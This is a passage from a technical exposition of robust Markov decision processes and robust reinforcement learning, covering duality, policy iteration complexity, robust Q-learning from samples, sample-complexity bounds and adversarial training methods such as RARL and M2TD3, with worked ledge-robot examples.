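The best mixture of two actions is rarely 50/50, and its probabilities can be irrational even when every number in the problem is rational. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent with a discount factor of 1/2 tries to leave a state. The first action succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown and lies between 0 and 1. The agent earns 1 if it leaves by the first action and 2 if it leaves by the second. Always using the same action guarantees nothing, since the adversary can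 choose p so that the action never succeeds. The best policy uses the first action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73, and guarantees 0.85.

Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary's choice in a state has k degrees of freedom, the agent never needs to mix more than k + 1 actions there. For example, two actions are enough when only one number is unknown.

In value iteration on an s-rectangular set, each state's update requires solving a small max-min problem over action probabilities and transition rows, instead of a separate minimisation for each action. The same contraction argument applies.

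### Does the order of play matter?

Max-min lets the adversary respond to the policy. In *min-max*, the adversary commits to a model first, and the agent then picks the best policy for it. The agent can never do worse by moving second. *Strong duality* holds when the two values are equal. In the ledge example, an adversary that moves first picks 0.8, the agent responds by choosing the floor, and the value is 4 in either order.

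Grand-Clément proves strong duality for compact sa-rectangular sets and for compact, convex s-rectangular sets. Without convexity, duality can fail in the s-rectangular case. In the earlier left-right example, an agent that knew which of the two models was true would earn 4.74, but the best policy guarantees only 4.29. When the set also includes all mixtures of the two models, both values fall to 2.37.

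The result does not follow directly from the standard minimax theorems. They require conditions such as concavity in the policy and convexity in the model, which the return over many steps may not satisfy. Grand-Clément's proof applies such a theorem to a single Bellman step, where the expression is linear in both the action probabilities and the rows of the transition matrix. It then uses rectangularity to combine the states, since both players can choose separately in each one.

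Strong duality yields a policy π* and a model P* that are best responses to each other. Solving P* as an ordinary MDP may not recover the robust policy π*, because P* can have other optimal policies with worse guarantees. In the example with rewards of 50 and 100, P* has x = 0.5, and every policy earns 75 against that model. The policy that always takes action a is therefore optimal for P*, but it guarantees only 55.

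Robust MDPs are closely related to *stochastic games*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In these games, two players' actions jointly determine the payoff and the next state. Satia and Lave noticed the resemblance in their 1973 paper on uncertain MDPs. An sa-rectangular robust MDP is a zero-sum stochastic game in which the players take turns. The agent moves in state s by choosing a, which leads to an intermediate state (s, a), where the adversary chooses a row from U(s, a). Each original step takes two turns, so the discount factor per turn is √γ. A convex s-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves, which is why the agent may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

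Players in a stochastic game can see each other's past moves, whereas an agent in a robust MDP sees the next state but not the probabilities that produced it. This difference does not matter when rewards are discounted, because both players then have optimal strategies that ignore the past. Conversely, Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, turn any turn-based game into a robust MDP. Wherever the opponent moves, they give the agent a single dummy action whose uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the opponent's options. An algorithm that solves robust MDPs with such sets therefore also solves turn-based games, so these robust MDPs are at least as hard to solve.

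### Robust policy iteration

Value iteration improves the values a little in every sweep, while *robust policy iteration* computes the exact worst-case value of the current policy. It then switches in every state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats both steps until no switch helps.

In the ledge example, the algorithm starts with the policy of always working on the ledge, which has a worst-case value of 3.57. Working one step on the floor and then following the old policy gives 0.4 + 0.9 × 3.57 = 3.61, so the algorithm switches to always working on the floor. That policy has a value of 4, and working one step on the ledge before following it would give 3.88, so the algorithm stops after two policy evaluations instead of dozens of sweeps.

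However, each evaluation takes a lot of computation because it requires completely solving the adversary's own MDP, whose actions are the available rows. Grand-Clément therefore regards the method as at first sight much more computationally intensive than value iteration.

Policy iteration is appealing because it can reach the exact answer in a number of steps that designers can bound in advance. Suppose the current policy is not optimal, and let g be the largest shortfall, measured at V*, between an action it uses and the best action in the same state. The policy's total loss is at most g/(1 − γ), and each round multiplies that loss by at most γ. The loss is therefore below g/2 after T rounds, where T is the smallest whole number with γᵀ < (1 − γ)/2. Any policy that used the worst action would have a loss of at least g, so no later policy uses it. Zhong and Ye make this argument, which Yinyu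 Ye first developed for ordinary MDPs. T is 29 at γ = 0.9 and 528 at γ = 0.99. Every T rounds eliminate at least one bad action, and with S states and A state-action pairs in total, there are at most A − S bad actions. Policy iteration therefore needs at most (A − S)T policy changes.

### Exact solutions and their cost

That bound limits the number of rounds, but each round involves an adversary's MDP with infinitely many actions. For a long time, nobody could bound the total work independently of the number of digits in the input. An algorithm is *strongly polynomial* if it has such a bound and the bound is polynomial in the number of variables and constraints. Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration for ordinary MDPs is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed.

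A 2021 paper by Behzadian and colleagues stated that robust MDPs with L∞ sets could be solved in polynomial time, citing a result on turn-based games. Asadi and colleagues explain that this does not follow, because the known translation into games covers only sa-rectangular sets and needs a separate action for every corner of each uncertainty set, of which there can be exponentially many. In January 2026 they proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for sa-rectangular L∞ sets with a fixed discount factor. Their proof uses a combinatorial lemma about the leading binary digits of sums and differences of a fixed list of numbers. Shortly after they proved it, Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently found a stronger version, which their paper also includes.

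Zhong and Ye improved the bound in October 2026 and extended the result to other sets. For total variation balls and intervals, the number of operations grows no faster than

(A − S + 1)(S⁴ + AS).

As the four-state table shows, the worst row depends only on how the next states rank by value, not on how far apart their values are. This limits how many times the adversary can change its choice of row. Wasserstein balls lack this property, and for them Zhong and Ye's bound contains S⁷ instead of S⁴. The analysis does not cover KL balls because it requires sets with flat faces.

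These bounds are more useful for showing what is possible than for choosing a method. With 100 states and five actions in each, the formula above gives about 40 billion, before constants that depend on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, value iteration gets within a millionth of the right values in 153 sweeps of about 50,000 operations each, or roughly 8 million operations in total. Most applications do not need exact values, since the uncertainty set is an estimate.

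Zhong and Ye also found an exact linear program for robust MDPs with sa-rectangular sets that have flat faces. Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs directly, but the same approach fails for robust MDPs because the constraints multiply the unknown probabilities by the unknown values. Listing every deterministic policy avoids this problem, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. In 2025 Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik found a convex formulation that approximates the answer. Zhong and Ye's program has variables for every round of a policy iteration run, so solving it carries out the run, and its size stays polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. No linear program with rational coefficients can do the same for all s-rectangular sets, because their optimal policies can have irrational probabilities.

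These results also require a fixed discount factor. If the discount factor is part of the input and can be arbitrarily close to 1, an exact linear program of polynomial size that can be constructed in polynomial time would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, which are played on graphs. Whether such an algorithm exists is a long-standing open problem.

### Robust policy gradient

When there are too many states to sweep through, reinforcement learning usually adjusts the parameters of a policy step by step in the direction that raises its return. The ordinary *policy gradient* is

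Σ over s of d(s) × Σ over a of Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s),

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s, and ∇π(a | s) describes how the probability of action a responds to the parameters. The robust gradient has the same form, but d and Q come from the model that is worst for the current policy. It needs no extra term for the way the worst model shifts as the policy changes. The adversary has already minimised the return, so its readjustment to a very small change in the policy has no first-order effect. If several models tie for worst, the return has a kink, and the formula gives one of several possible slopes.

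Suppose the robot chooses the ledge half the time. Under the nominal model, the slope of its return with respect to the probability of choosing the ledge is 1.14, so ordinary gradient ascent makes it choose the ledge more often. Under the worst model the slope is −0.33, so robust gradient ascent makes it choose the floor more often.

The difficulty is to find d and Q for a model that the agent never runs. Kumar and colleagues showed that for norm balls, the worst model differs from the nominal one in a very simple way. In every row, the adversary shifts probability in the same direction u, and only the size of the shift varies with the state and action. For total variation, u takes from the highest-valued state and gives to the lowest. This is a *rank-one* change to the transition matrix, and a standard formula for such changes then gives the worst-case visits:

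d_worst = d − [ γ(d·b) / (1 + γ(e·b)) ] e.

Here b(s) is the average size of the shift in state s under the policy. For total variation, e(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s when the process starts in the highest-valued state, minus the number when it starts in the lowest-valued one. A dot denotes a sum of products over states. The robust gradient differs from the ordinary one in the subtracted term and in the penalty for spread that enters Q. For the policy that always takes the ledge, the formula lowers the discounted visits to the start state from 5.26 to 3.57. Each visit earns 1, so these are also the policy's nominal and worst-case returns.

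With S states and A actions per state, computing the robust gradient to accuracy e takes on the order of S²A log(1/e) operations, the same as for the ordinary gradient. Finding the worst model by general convex optimisation takes on the order of S⁴A log(1/e) operations for sa-rectangular sets and S⁴A³ log(1/e) for s-rectangular ones. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, their updates were about a hundred times faster than those of earlier robust methods. Part of the speedup comes from allowing negative probabilities, so the policy may be optimised against models that cannot exist.

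Kumar and colleagues cite earlier proofs that gradient ascent with exact gradients reaches a global optimum, even though the robust return is not a concave function of the policy and ascent on such functions can get stuck. The proofs also show that it comes within e of the optimum after on the order of S⁴A²/e⁴ steps. Under this bound, ten times the accuracy can take ten thousand times as many steps, whereas value iteration at a discount factor of 0.9 needs only 22 more sweeps. Gradient ascent has the advantage that every term in the gradient comes from the nominal model, so an agent can estimate the gradient from ordinary runs of the simulator.

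## Learning a worst-case policy from samples

The methods above assume that the nominal probabilities are known. A learning agent usually has only a simulator or a file of recorded steps, and each step shows a single next state drawn from the nominal model. That is enough for the ordinary Bellman update, which uses the average next value under the nominal model, because the value of one observed next state is a noisy but unbiased estimate of that average. The robust update uses the average under the worst model in the set, and none of the data come from that model.

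### Why sampled worst cases are too optimistic

The dual formulas solve part of the problem because their only expectation is under the nominal model, so the agent can estimate it from data. The obvious method is to replace the nominal probabilities with observed frequencies and solve the dual problem. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, point out that the resulting estimate of the worst-case value is generally biased, because that value is not a linear function of the nominal probabilities.

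The ledge example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose again that the start state is worth 4 and a fallen robot 0, and that each set's radius is just large enough for the adversary to lower the chance of a safe step from 0.9 to 0.8. The true worst-case next value is then 3.2. The table shows the agent's average estimate of this value from one observed step.

| Set | True worst-case next value | Average one-sample estimate |
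|---|---|---|
| KL, radius 0.044 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Chi-square, radius 0.11 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Total variation, radius 0.10 | 3.2 | 3.24 |
| Contamination, radius 0.11 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

One observed step gives a deterministic estimated row. A KL or chi-square ball around that row contains only the row itself, so the estimated worst case is the observed value. These values average 3.6, the nominal figure, so an agent that learned this way would be running ordinary Q-learning, whatever the radius. Two samples per update bring the KL average down to 3.49, and with larger samples the bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size. Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* that existing methods typically need at least on the order of 1/ε samples per update to reach accuracy ε. With that many samples, they are in effect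 estimating the transition probabilities, which *model-free* methods are supposed to avoid.

### Robust Q-learning with a contamination set

The contamination set has no bias because its worst case is linear in the nominal probabilities: with a fixed probability R, the adversary sends the agent to the worst state there is. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, built a Q-learning algorithm on this fact. It keeps a table of Q values and repeats four steps:

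1. In state s, take an action a from some exploratory policy, and observe the reward r and next state s′.
2. Set the value V of each state to its highest Q value, and find the lowest of these values, V_min.
3. Compute the target r + γ[(1 − R)V(s′) + R V_min].
4. Move Q(s, a) a small fraction of the way towards the target.

Wang and Zou minimise costs, so they take a maximum over states in step 2. With R = 1/9 and the values above, a safe step by the ledge gives a target of 4.2 and a fall gives 1. The expected target is 3.88, which is the exact robust update for the ledge.

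Wang and Zou proved that the Q values converge to the robust optimum for any discount factor below 1, provided that the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Their sample bound has the same form as the one for ordinary Q-learning. The algorithm needs no more memory than a Q table, whereas a stored transition model is larger than the table by a factor equal to the number of states.

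V_min is the same for every state and action, so the term γR V_min adds a constant to every reward and cannot change which policy is best. Without that term, the problem is an ordinary one with a discount factor of γ(1 − R), which helps explain the match with ordinary Q-learning. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1/9, the robust agent learns the policy that an ordinary agent would learn at a discount factor of 0.8. If R is the same everywhere, the robot chooses the ledge, as it did with a total variation ball around each row.

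Wang and Zou trained both kinds of agent on two small control problems in which some moves led to a random state, then tested them without this disturbance. The robust agent earned more reward, and its lead grew with the amount of disturbance in training. By the argument above, ordinary Q-learning with a suitably lower discount factor should have done just as well.

### Correcting the bias for KL sets

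For KL sets, the agent can estimate the bias and subtract it. It picks a random whole number N, where N = n has probability g(1 − g)ⁿ, and draws 2^(N+1) next states. It computes the worst-case value for the full sample and for each half, subtracts the average of the two half-sample values from the full-sample value, and divides the difference by the probability of the N it picked. It then adds the value of a single next state. Averaged over N, each correction cancels the bias left at the previous sample size, so the total is unbiased.

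Liu and colleagues introduced this estimator to robust Q-learning in 2022 with g below 1/2, which makes the expected number of samples per update infinite. Wang, Si and colleagues chose g between 1/2 and 3/4, which makes the expected number finite (six next states at g = 0.6). They also proved the first finite sample bound for model-free learning with KL sets. The bound contains the factor 1/p⁶, where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. This factor is one million for the ledge, where p = 0.1.

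Wang and Zhang avoid the inner problem altogether. For a small radius ρ, the worst-case next value is close to

mean − √(2ρ) × standard deviation,

with both taken under the nominal model. For the ledge this gives 3.6 − 0.36 = 3.24, against the true 3.2. A standard deviation is still not linear in the probabilities, but it depends only on the averages of V and V², and one sample gives an unbiased estimate of each. The algorithm therefore keeps running averages of both and adjusts the Q values more slowly, so that the averages have time to settle. Its error falls with the square root of the number of updates, as in ordinary estimation. The proof requires γ(1 + √(2ρ)) < 1, which at γ = 0.9 limits the radius to 0.006, far below the 0.044 of the example, although Wang and Zhang find that the method often works well beyond that limit.

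### Robust Fitted Q-Iteration

All these algorithms keep a separate entry for every state-action pair. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, dealt with problems too large for that, and with an agent that has only a fixed dataset. Their algorithm, Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), uses total variation balls. When the lowest value of any state is zero, the dual formula for radius ρ can take the form

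worst-case next value = max over η of ( E[min(V(s′), η)] − ρη ),

where E is the nominal expectation. The best η is a cut-off near the top of the range of next values, and next states worth more than η have a total nominal probability of at most ρ. In the earlier four-state example, with values of 10, 6, 3 and 0 and ρ = 0.2, the cut-off is 6. Clipping the 10 to 6 lowers the expected value from 4.9 to 4.5, and subtracting 0.2 × 6 gives 3.3, as before.

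This formula is biased only because η is chosen to fit each small sample. If η stays at 4 for the ledge, a safe step gives 3.6, a fall gives −0.4, and the average is exactly 3.2. RFQI therefore learns the cut-off η from the whole dataset, as a function g(s, a), before it computes any targets. Fixing the multiplier λ in the same way would not remove the bias for a KL ball, because its dual formula would still take the logarithm of an expectation.

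The inputs are the recorded steps (s, a, r, s′), the radius, a class of candidate Q functions and a class of candidate cut-off functions. Starting from Q = 0, each round has four steps:

1. For every recorded next state, set V(s′) to the highest current Q value there.
2. Choose the g that maximises the average of min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − ρg(s, a) over the dataset.
3. Give each record the target r + γ[min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − ρg(s, a)].
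4. Fit a new Q function to the targets by least squares.

After the last round, the output is the policy that takes the action with the highest Q value in each state.

Panaganti and colleagues proved that this policy is close to the robust optimum under four assumptions. First, the dataset must cover every state-action pair that any policy could visit under the nominal model. Second, applying the robust update to a candidate Q function must give a function close to another candidate. Third, the candidate cut-off functions must include a nearly optimal one for each candidate Q function. Fourth, there must be a *fail state*, such as a collapsed robot, that earns no reward and that the agent can never leave under any model in the set.

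The fail state has the lowest value. Without it, finding the lowest value among a huge number of states would be infeasible. The fail state also makes data from the nominal model sufficient, because the adversary does the most harm by sending the agent there. The agent therefore never needs to visit any other state more often under the worst model than under the nominal one.

The number of records required by their bound grows as 1/ρ², a factor that the bound for ordinary offline learning does not have. The bound therefore becomes infinite as the radius ρ goes to zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary offline learning. The factor probably comes from the proof, since later bounds for total variation sets in small problems do not have it.

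### How many samples robust learning needs

*Sample complexity* is the number of next states a learner must draw to find, with high probability, a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible. Most results assume a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions in each, and H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary, non-robust learning needs on the order of SAH³/ε² samples, and no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

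Panaganti and Kalathil (2021) gave early sample-complexity bounds for three distances in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. Their method estimates the nominal model from sample frequencies and runs robust value iteration on the estimate. All three bounds were higher than the non-robust one, and the KL bound grew exponentially with the horizon. For total variation, they said it was unclear whether the extra factors were fundamental. The table compares their bounds with later ones, and p in the table is again the smallest positive nominal probability.

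| Set and radius | Early upper bound | Later upper bound | Later bound against ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | S²AH⁴/ε² | SAH² min(H, 1/ρ)/ε² | Same up to ρ = 1/H, then lower |
| Chi-square | S²AH⁴(1 + ρ)/ε² | SAH⁴(1 + ρ)/ε² | Higher by at least a factor of H |
| KL, ρ below both p and 1/H² | S²AH⁴eᴴ/(ρ²ε²) | SAH³/ε² | Same |
| KL, ρ from 1 to ln(1/p) | as above | SAH³(1/p + Heᵖ)/ε², with ρ as the exponent of e | Higher by at least a factor of H |
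| KL, ρ at least ln(1/p) | as above | SA/p | Independent of ε, so lower for small ε |

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) proved the later bounds for total variation and chi-square in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. They also proved a matching lower bound for total variation, so robust learning under total variation never needs more samples than ordinary learning. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, it needs about a tenth as many. This is because the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, so the starting state matters for only about 1/ρ steps. The gap between the best and worst state values is therefore at most about 1/ρ instead of H.

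This reduction in samples depends on measuring the error in absolute terms. In the same example, the values span about 10 instead of 100, so an error of 1 is a tenth of the range instead of a hundredth. If the learner must get within a given fraction of the range, then by the same formulas robust learning needs about ten times as many samples as ordinary learning.

For chi-square sets, Shi and colleagues proved that at a radius around 1 any method needs about H times as many samples as ordinary learning. Their lower bound keeps growing once the radius is very large. Chi-square and KL adversaries can only reweight next states to which the estimated model gives positive probability, so the learner has to estimate rare events well. If its samples contain no falls, no model in the estimated set includes one, however large the radius.

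The KL bounds took longer to improve. The best earlier bound, SAH⁴/(pε²), had lost the exponential factor but was still too high for small radii. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, lowered the upper bound and completed the lower bounds for every radius. For radii between 1/H and ln(1/p), the lower bound is

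(SAH³/ε²) × max(1, Hρe^ρ, ρ²/(Hp)).

At γ = 0.99, p = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the bracketed factor is about 270, and the upper bound is almost the same. A gap remains for some other radii, especially when p is very small.

The requirement changes once the radius reaches ln(1/p), because the adversary can then make any possible next state certain. Moving all the probability onto a next state with nominal probability q takes a KL radius of ln(1/q). The learner now faces a *worst-path* problem, in which it maximises the lowest total reward that could occur. For the ledge, the threshold is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, beyond which the robot must assume that its first step by the ledge ends in a fall.

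In this regime the learner needs to know only which next states are possible, not their probabilities. When p = 0.1, it takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. Once every possible next state has appeared, further samples add nothing, so the bound doesn't depend on ε. A very large KL radius can therefore reduce the number of samples needed to learn a policy, but only because it makes the objective so pessimistic.

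### Learning by interaction

With a generative model, the learner can sample transitions from any state. An agent that learns by interaction can sample only from states it reaches, and the worst-case model may lead to states that the nominal model never reaches. Suppose a robot never falls on the training floor, but the real floor sometimes drops it into a pit with two buttons, only one of which lifts it out. With a generative model, the designers can place the robot in the pit and try both buttons. A robot that learns only by interaction never reaches the pit during training, so no exploration strategy can help it learn which button to press.

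Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, call this the "curse of support shift". For total variation sets, they constructed a set of problems and showed that every algorithm has a *regret* (the total shortfall in worst-case value over all training episodes) of at least the order of ρ × episode length × number of episodes on at least one of them. The average shortfall per episode then never goes to zero, however long the agent trains. KL and chi-square sets exclude transitions that are impossible under the nominal model, but a state that is very hard to reach in training still causes a milder form of the problem.

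Learning becomes possible again if the lowest optimal worst-case value of any state is zero. The worst the adversary can do is then to send the agent to a state with value zero, where there is nothing useful to learn. The fail state in RFQI is a special case. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates the transitions, favours actions it has rarely tried and plans against the worst case. For episodes of T steps, it needs on the order of min(T, 1/ρ) × T²SA/ε² samples, which again falls as the radius grows. The permanent falls in the ledge example satisfy the assumption. If the robot can always climb out of the pit and earn more, the pit example violates the assumption unless some other state has a value of zero.

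Earlier work on learning by interaction mostly assumed that this difficulty would not arise. Wang and Zou's sample bound, for example, is inversely proportional to how often the agent visits the rarest state-action pair, so it is infinite if the agent never visits one of the pairs.

### Neural networks and missed models

Most of these guarantees apply to tables with one entry per state-action pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings as a weakness of reinforcement learning in general, and robust reinforcement learning shares it. RFQI's theorem allows other function classes, but it assumes that each fitting step finds the best function in the class, which training a neural network does not ensure.

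The theorem's bound is also very large for networks. For a million 16-bit parameters, with γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, it is about 10¹⁵ recorded steps, ignoring constant factors. Networks may well learn from far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

More data also cannot fix an uncertainty set that excludes the real transition probabilities. Extra samples from a simulator bring the estimate closer to the simulator's probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the simulator gives a safe step by the ledge a probability of 0.9 and the total variation radius is 0.1. With unlimited samples, we could establish that the ledge policy is worth at least 3.57 under every model in the set. But if the real probability is 0.7, which is outside the set, the policy is worth 2.70.

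## Adversarial training against changed dynamics

The exact robust update minimises over transition rows for every state and action, which is infeasible for a walking robot whose state consists of 17 continuous numbers. *Adversarial training* replaces that minimisation with a second neural network, which observes the state and disturbs the simulation within a set limit. This opponent learns to lower the agent's return while the agent learns to raise it. Designers need only a simulator in which they can apply the disturbance.

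In exchange, they lose the guarantee that the exact minimum provides. The return against a trained adversary is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because another disturbance could lower the return further.

### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, brought Morimoto and Doya's actor and disturber to deep neural networks. They kept the idea from H-infinity control that errors in a model act like extra forces. For example, higher friction at a robot's foot resembles a force on the foot against the direction of motion. Their algorithm, RARL, repeats two phases:

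1. With the adversary fixed, run episodes in which both networks act, and update the agent to raise its return.
2. With the agent fixed, run more episodes and update the adversary, whose reward at each step is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

Both networks learned with TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated machines, choosing where the adversary could push each one and capping the force it could use. For example, it could push an inverted pendulum at its centre, a one-legged hopper on its foot, a two-legged walker on both feet, and a "half-cheetah" on its torso and both feet.

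They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. The table gives the return of each method's best policy in the unchanged simulator, with no adversary.

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL's best policy was slightly worse on two tasks, but its average over the 50 runs was higher on all four harder tasks. When Pinto and colleagues changed the torso mass and the friction after training, RARL's policies kept more of their return for most combinations. RARL's policies also did better when the researchers trained new adversaries against the finished policies. That test favours RARL, since its agents had trained against forces of the same kind.

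The adversaries found attacks that a designer might miss. For example, when the cart under the pendulum moved fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the agent could have slowed the cart to steady the pole.

### The uncertainty set behind a force

A force adversary defines an uncertainty set without anyone writing it down. Let P(s′ | s, a, f) be the simulator's transition probabilities when the adversary applies force f. If the adversary picks f from a distribution ν over the permitted forces, the agent faces the rows

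P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_f ν(f) P(s′ | s, a, f), for every action a.

The adversary can choose a different ν in each state, but it acts at the same time as the agent, so the same ν applies to every action in that state. The set of transition models is therefore s-rectangular and convex, and the best policy may have to randomise. The cap on the force corresponds to the radius of the set.

The set covers some changes of mass. Suppose a motor pushes a cart on a level, frictionless track with force u. If the cart is 20% heavier than in the simulator, it accelerates exactly as the simulated cart would with an extra force of −u/6. An adversary with a sixth of the motor's strength can therefore imitate the heavier cart. The policy also has to prepare for adversary forces that added mass would not imitate, such as ones that push the cart along or change direction from one state to the next.

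### Adversaries that take over the controls

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, gave the adversary access to the agent's own controls instead. They defined two versions, each with a strength α between 0 and 1:

- In the *probabilistic* version, the adversary's action ā replaces the agent's action a with probability α.
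- In the *noisy* version, the machine executes the blend (1 − α)a + αā.

Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to an error in the robot's mass. In the noisy version, with α = 0.1 and motor commands between −1 and 1, the adversary can reduce a full-power command of 1 to 0.8.

They proved that the probabilistic version is a robust MDP with the set

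{ (1 − α)P + αP^π̄ : π̄ any policy },

where P^π̄ gives the transitions when the adversary's policy π̄ acts. The rewards change in the same way. This is a contamination set whose arbitrary part must come from something the machine itself can do. The restriction makes the set less pessimistic, but it can also exclude the danger that matters. In the ledge example, no action makes a fall more than 10% likely under the nominal model. With α = 0.1, the most harmful thing the adversary can do to a robot working by the ledge is to send it to the floor, where it earns less. The robot's value drops only from 5.26 to 5.19, so it stays by the ledge and remains unprepared for ice.

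The probabilistic version always has a deterministic optimal policy, and Tessler and colleagues proved that an alternating update scheme converges to it when every step is exact. The noisy version may require randomisation, but they trained deterministic networks for both and describe the result as a heuristic.

Tessler and colleagues tuned α on the hopper and then used 0.1 for both versions. In most of their simulated tasks, both versions did better than the standard algorithm when the mass changed or random actions replaced the chosen ones, and also when nothing changed. They suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser, discouraging policies that fit the training conditions too closely. In the probabilistic version, its interference also makes the agent explore. These benefits have nothing to do with the worst case, so a higher score after adversarial training is weak evidence that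 the agent has solved the max-min problem.

### Adversaries over physical parameters

When designers know which physical quantities are doubtful, the adversary can choose those directly. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, addressed

max over π of min over θ in Θ of R(π, P_θ),

where θ stands for the doubtful parameters and stays fixed throughout an episode. Their algorithm, M2TD3, extends TD3, a standard method that trains a critic and a deterministic policy. The critic takes the parameters as an extra input, so Q(s, a, θ) estimates the return if the world has parameters θ. Every stored step includes the θ of its episode, and the critic learns from it by the ordinary Bellman update. The policy and an estimate θ̂ of the worst parameters then pull in opposite directions on

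J(π, θ̂) = average over stored states s of Q(s, π(s), θ̂).

The policy takes gradient steps up and θ̂ takes gradient steps down.

Because one θ̂ applies in all states, the method avoids the main objection to rectangular sets. It also needs no worst-case Bellman equation, because the critic solves an ordinary problem for each θ. However, J is only an approximation, because it averages over states that the agent visited under many different parameters, while the true return under θ̂ depends on the states the agent would visit under θ̂.

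Following the gradient to a single θ̂ can also miss the worst case. A robot might fail both when it is very light and when it is very heavy, and a θ̂ that has moved towards heavy will miss the failure at the light end. M2TD3, by Tanabe and colleagues, therefore keeps several candidates. The policy trains against whichever is currently worst, and the gradient updates only that candidate. M2TD3 replaces a candidate with a random one if it comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. On 19 simulated tasks, its worst-case performance matched or exceeded that of several earlier methods.

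### Cycling

All these methods follow gradients in a two-player game, and such play need not settle down. In the earlier example with rewards of 50 and 100, let q be the probability that the agent takes action a, and x the adversary's choice. The expected reward is

75 − 100(q − 0.5)(x − 0.5),

and the solution is q = x = 0.5. Suppose both players move at the same time, each by a tenth of the other's distance from 0.5. They circle the solution, and their distance from it doubles about every 140 steps until they reach the limits on q and x. If they take turns, they keep circling at roughly the same distance. If each computes a full best response in turn, which RARL approaches when its phases are long, the agent jumps between a and b for ever. Stopping at any of those moments gives a policy that guarantees 55, although a coin toss guarantees 75.

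*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes the same problem with a robot walking east in a crosswind. If a single adversary always blows from the north in some state, the robot learns to lean north there. Without the wind it may fall over, and a new adversary can blow from the south. Adding random noise to the adversary's output does not help much, because the gusts cancel on average and the robot never experiences a strong, steady wind that could come from either side.

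Vinitsky and colleagues instead train many adversaries, each starting from a different random network, and draw one at random for each episode. Each adversary learns only from its own episodes. The population helps because real adversaries lag behind the agent's policy and get stuck in different local optima. An agent that has learned to resist the north wind still meets the south wind in other episodes. If every adversary found the exact worst response to the current policy, the population would add nothing, because they would all reduce the agent's return to the same minimum. A larger population leaves each adversary with less experience, so the researchers expected diminishing returns from adding more.

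The experiments used a hopper, a half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant". Training against a single adversary did not consistently improve robustness to altered dynamics, and new adversaries could easily exploit the resulting policy. Training against a population of adversaries improved robustness on all three.

*Langevin sampling* produces varied opponents with a single network per player. It adds random noise to every gradient step, so the parameters keep moving instead of settling at one point, and they spend more time in regions that are good for that player. Each player therefore trains against a distribution of opponents.

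Another remedy is to train against a sequence of fixed models instead of a changing opponent. The designers train an agent on one model, search for the model in which it does worst, and train on that one, adding the Q function from each run to a list. In each state, the final policy takes the action whose lowest Q value on the list is highest. For the ledge, the list contains the Q functions for safe-step probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The lowest Q values are 3.88 for the ledge and 4 for the floor, so the robot correctly chooses the floor. Each training run is ordinary reinforcement learning and can't cycle. But each Q value is the expected return if the agent acts optimally for a known model from the next step on, so the lowest value on the list can overstate what the agent can guarantee.

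### Instability

Zhang, Hu and Başar tested alternating updates on a case where theory gives the exact answer. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study linear systems with quadratic costs, including one whose state x is a single number. The next state is

2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

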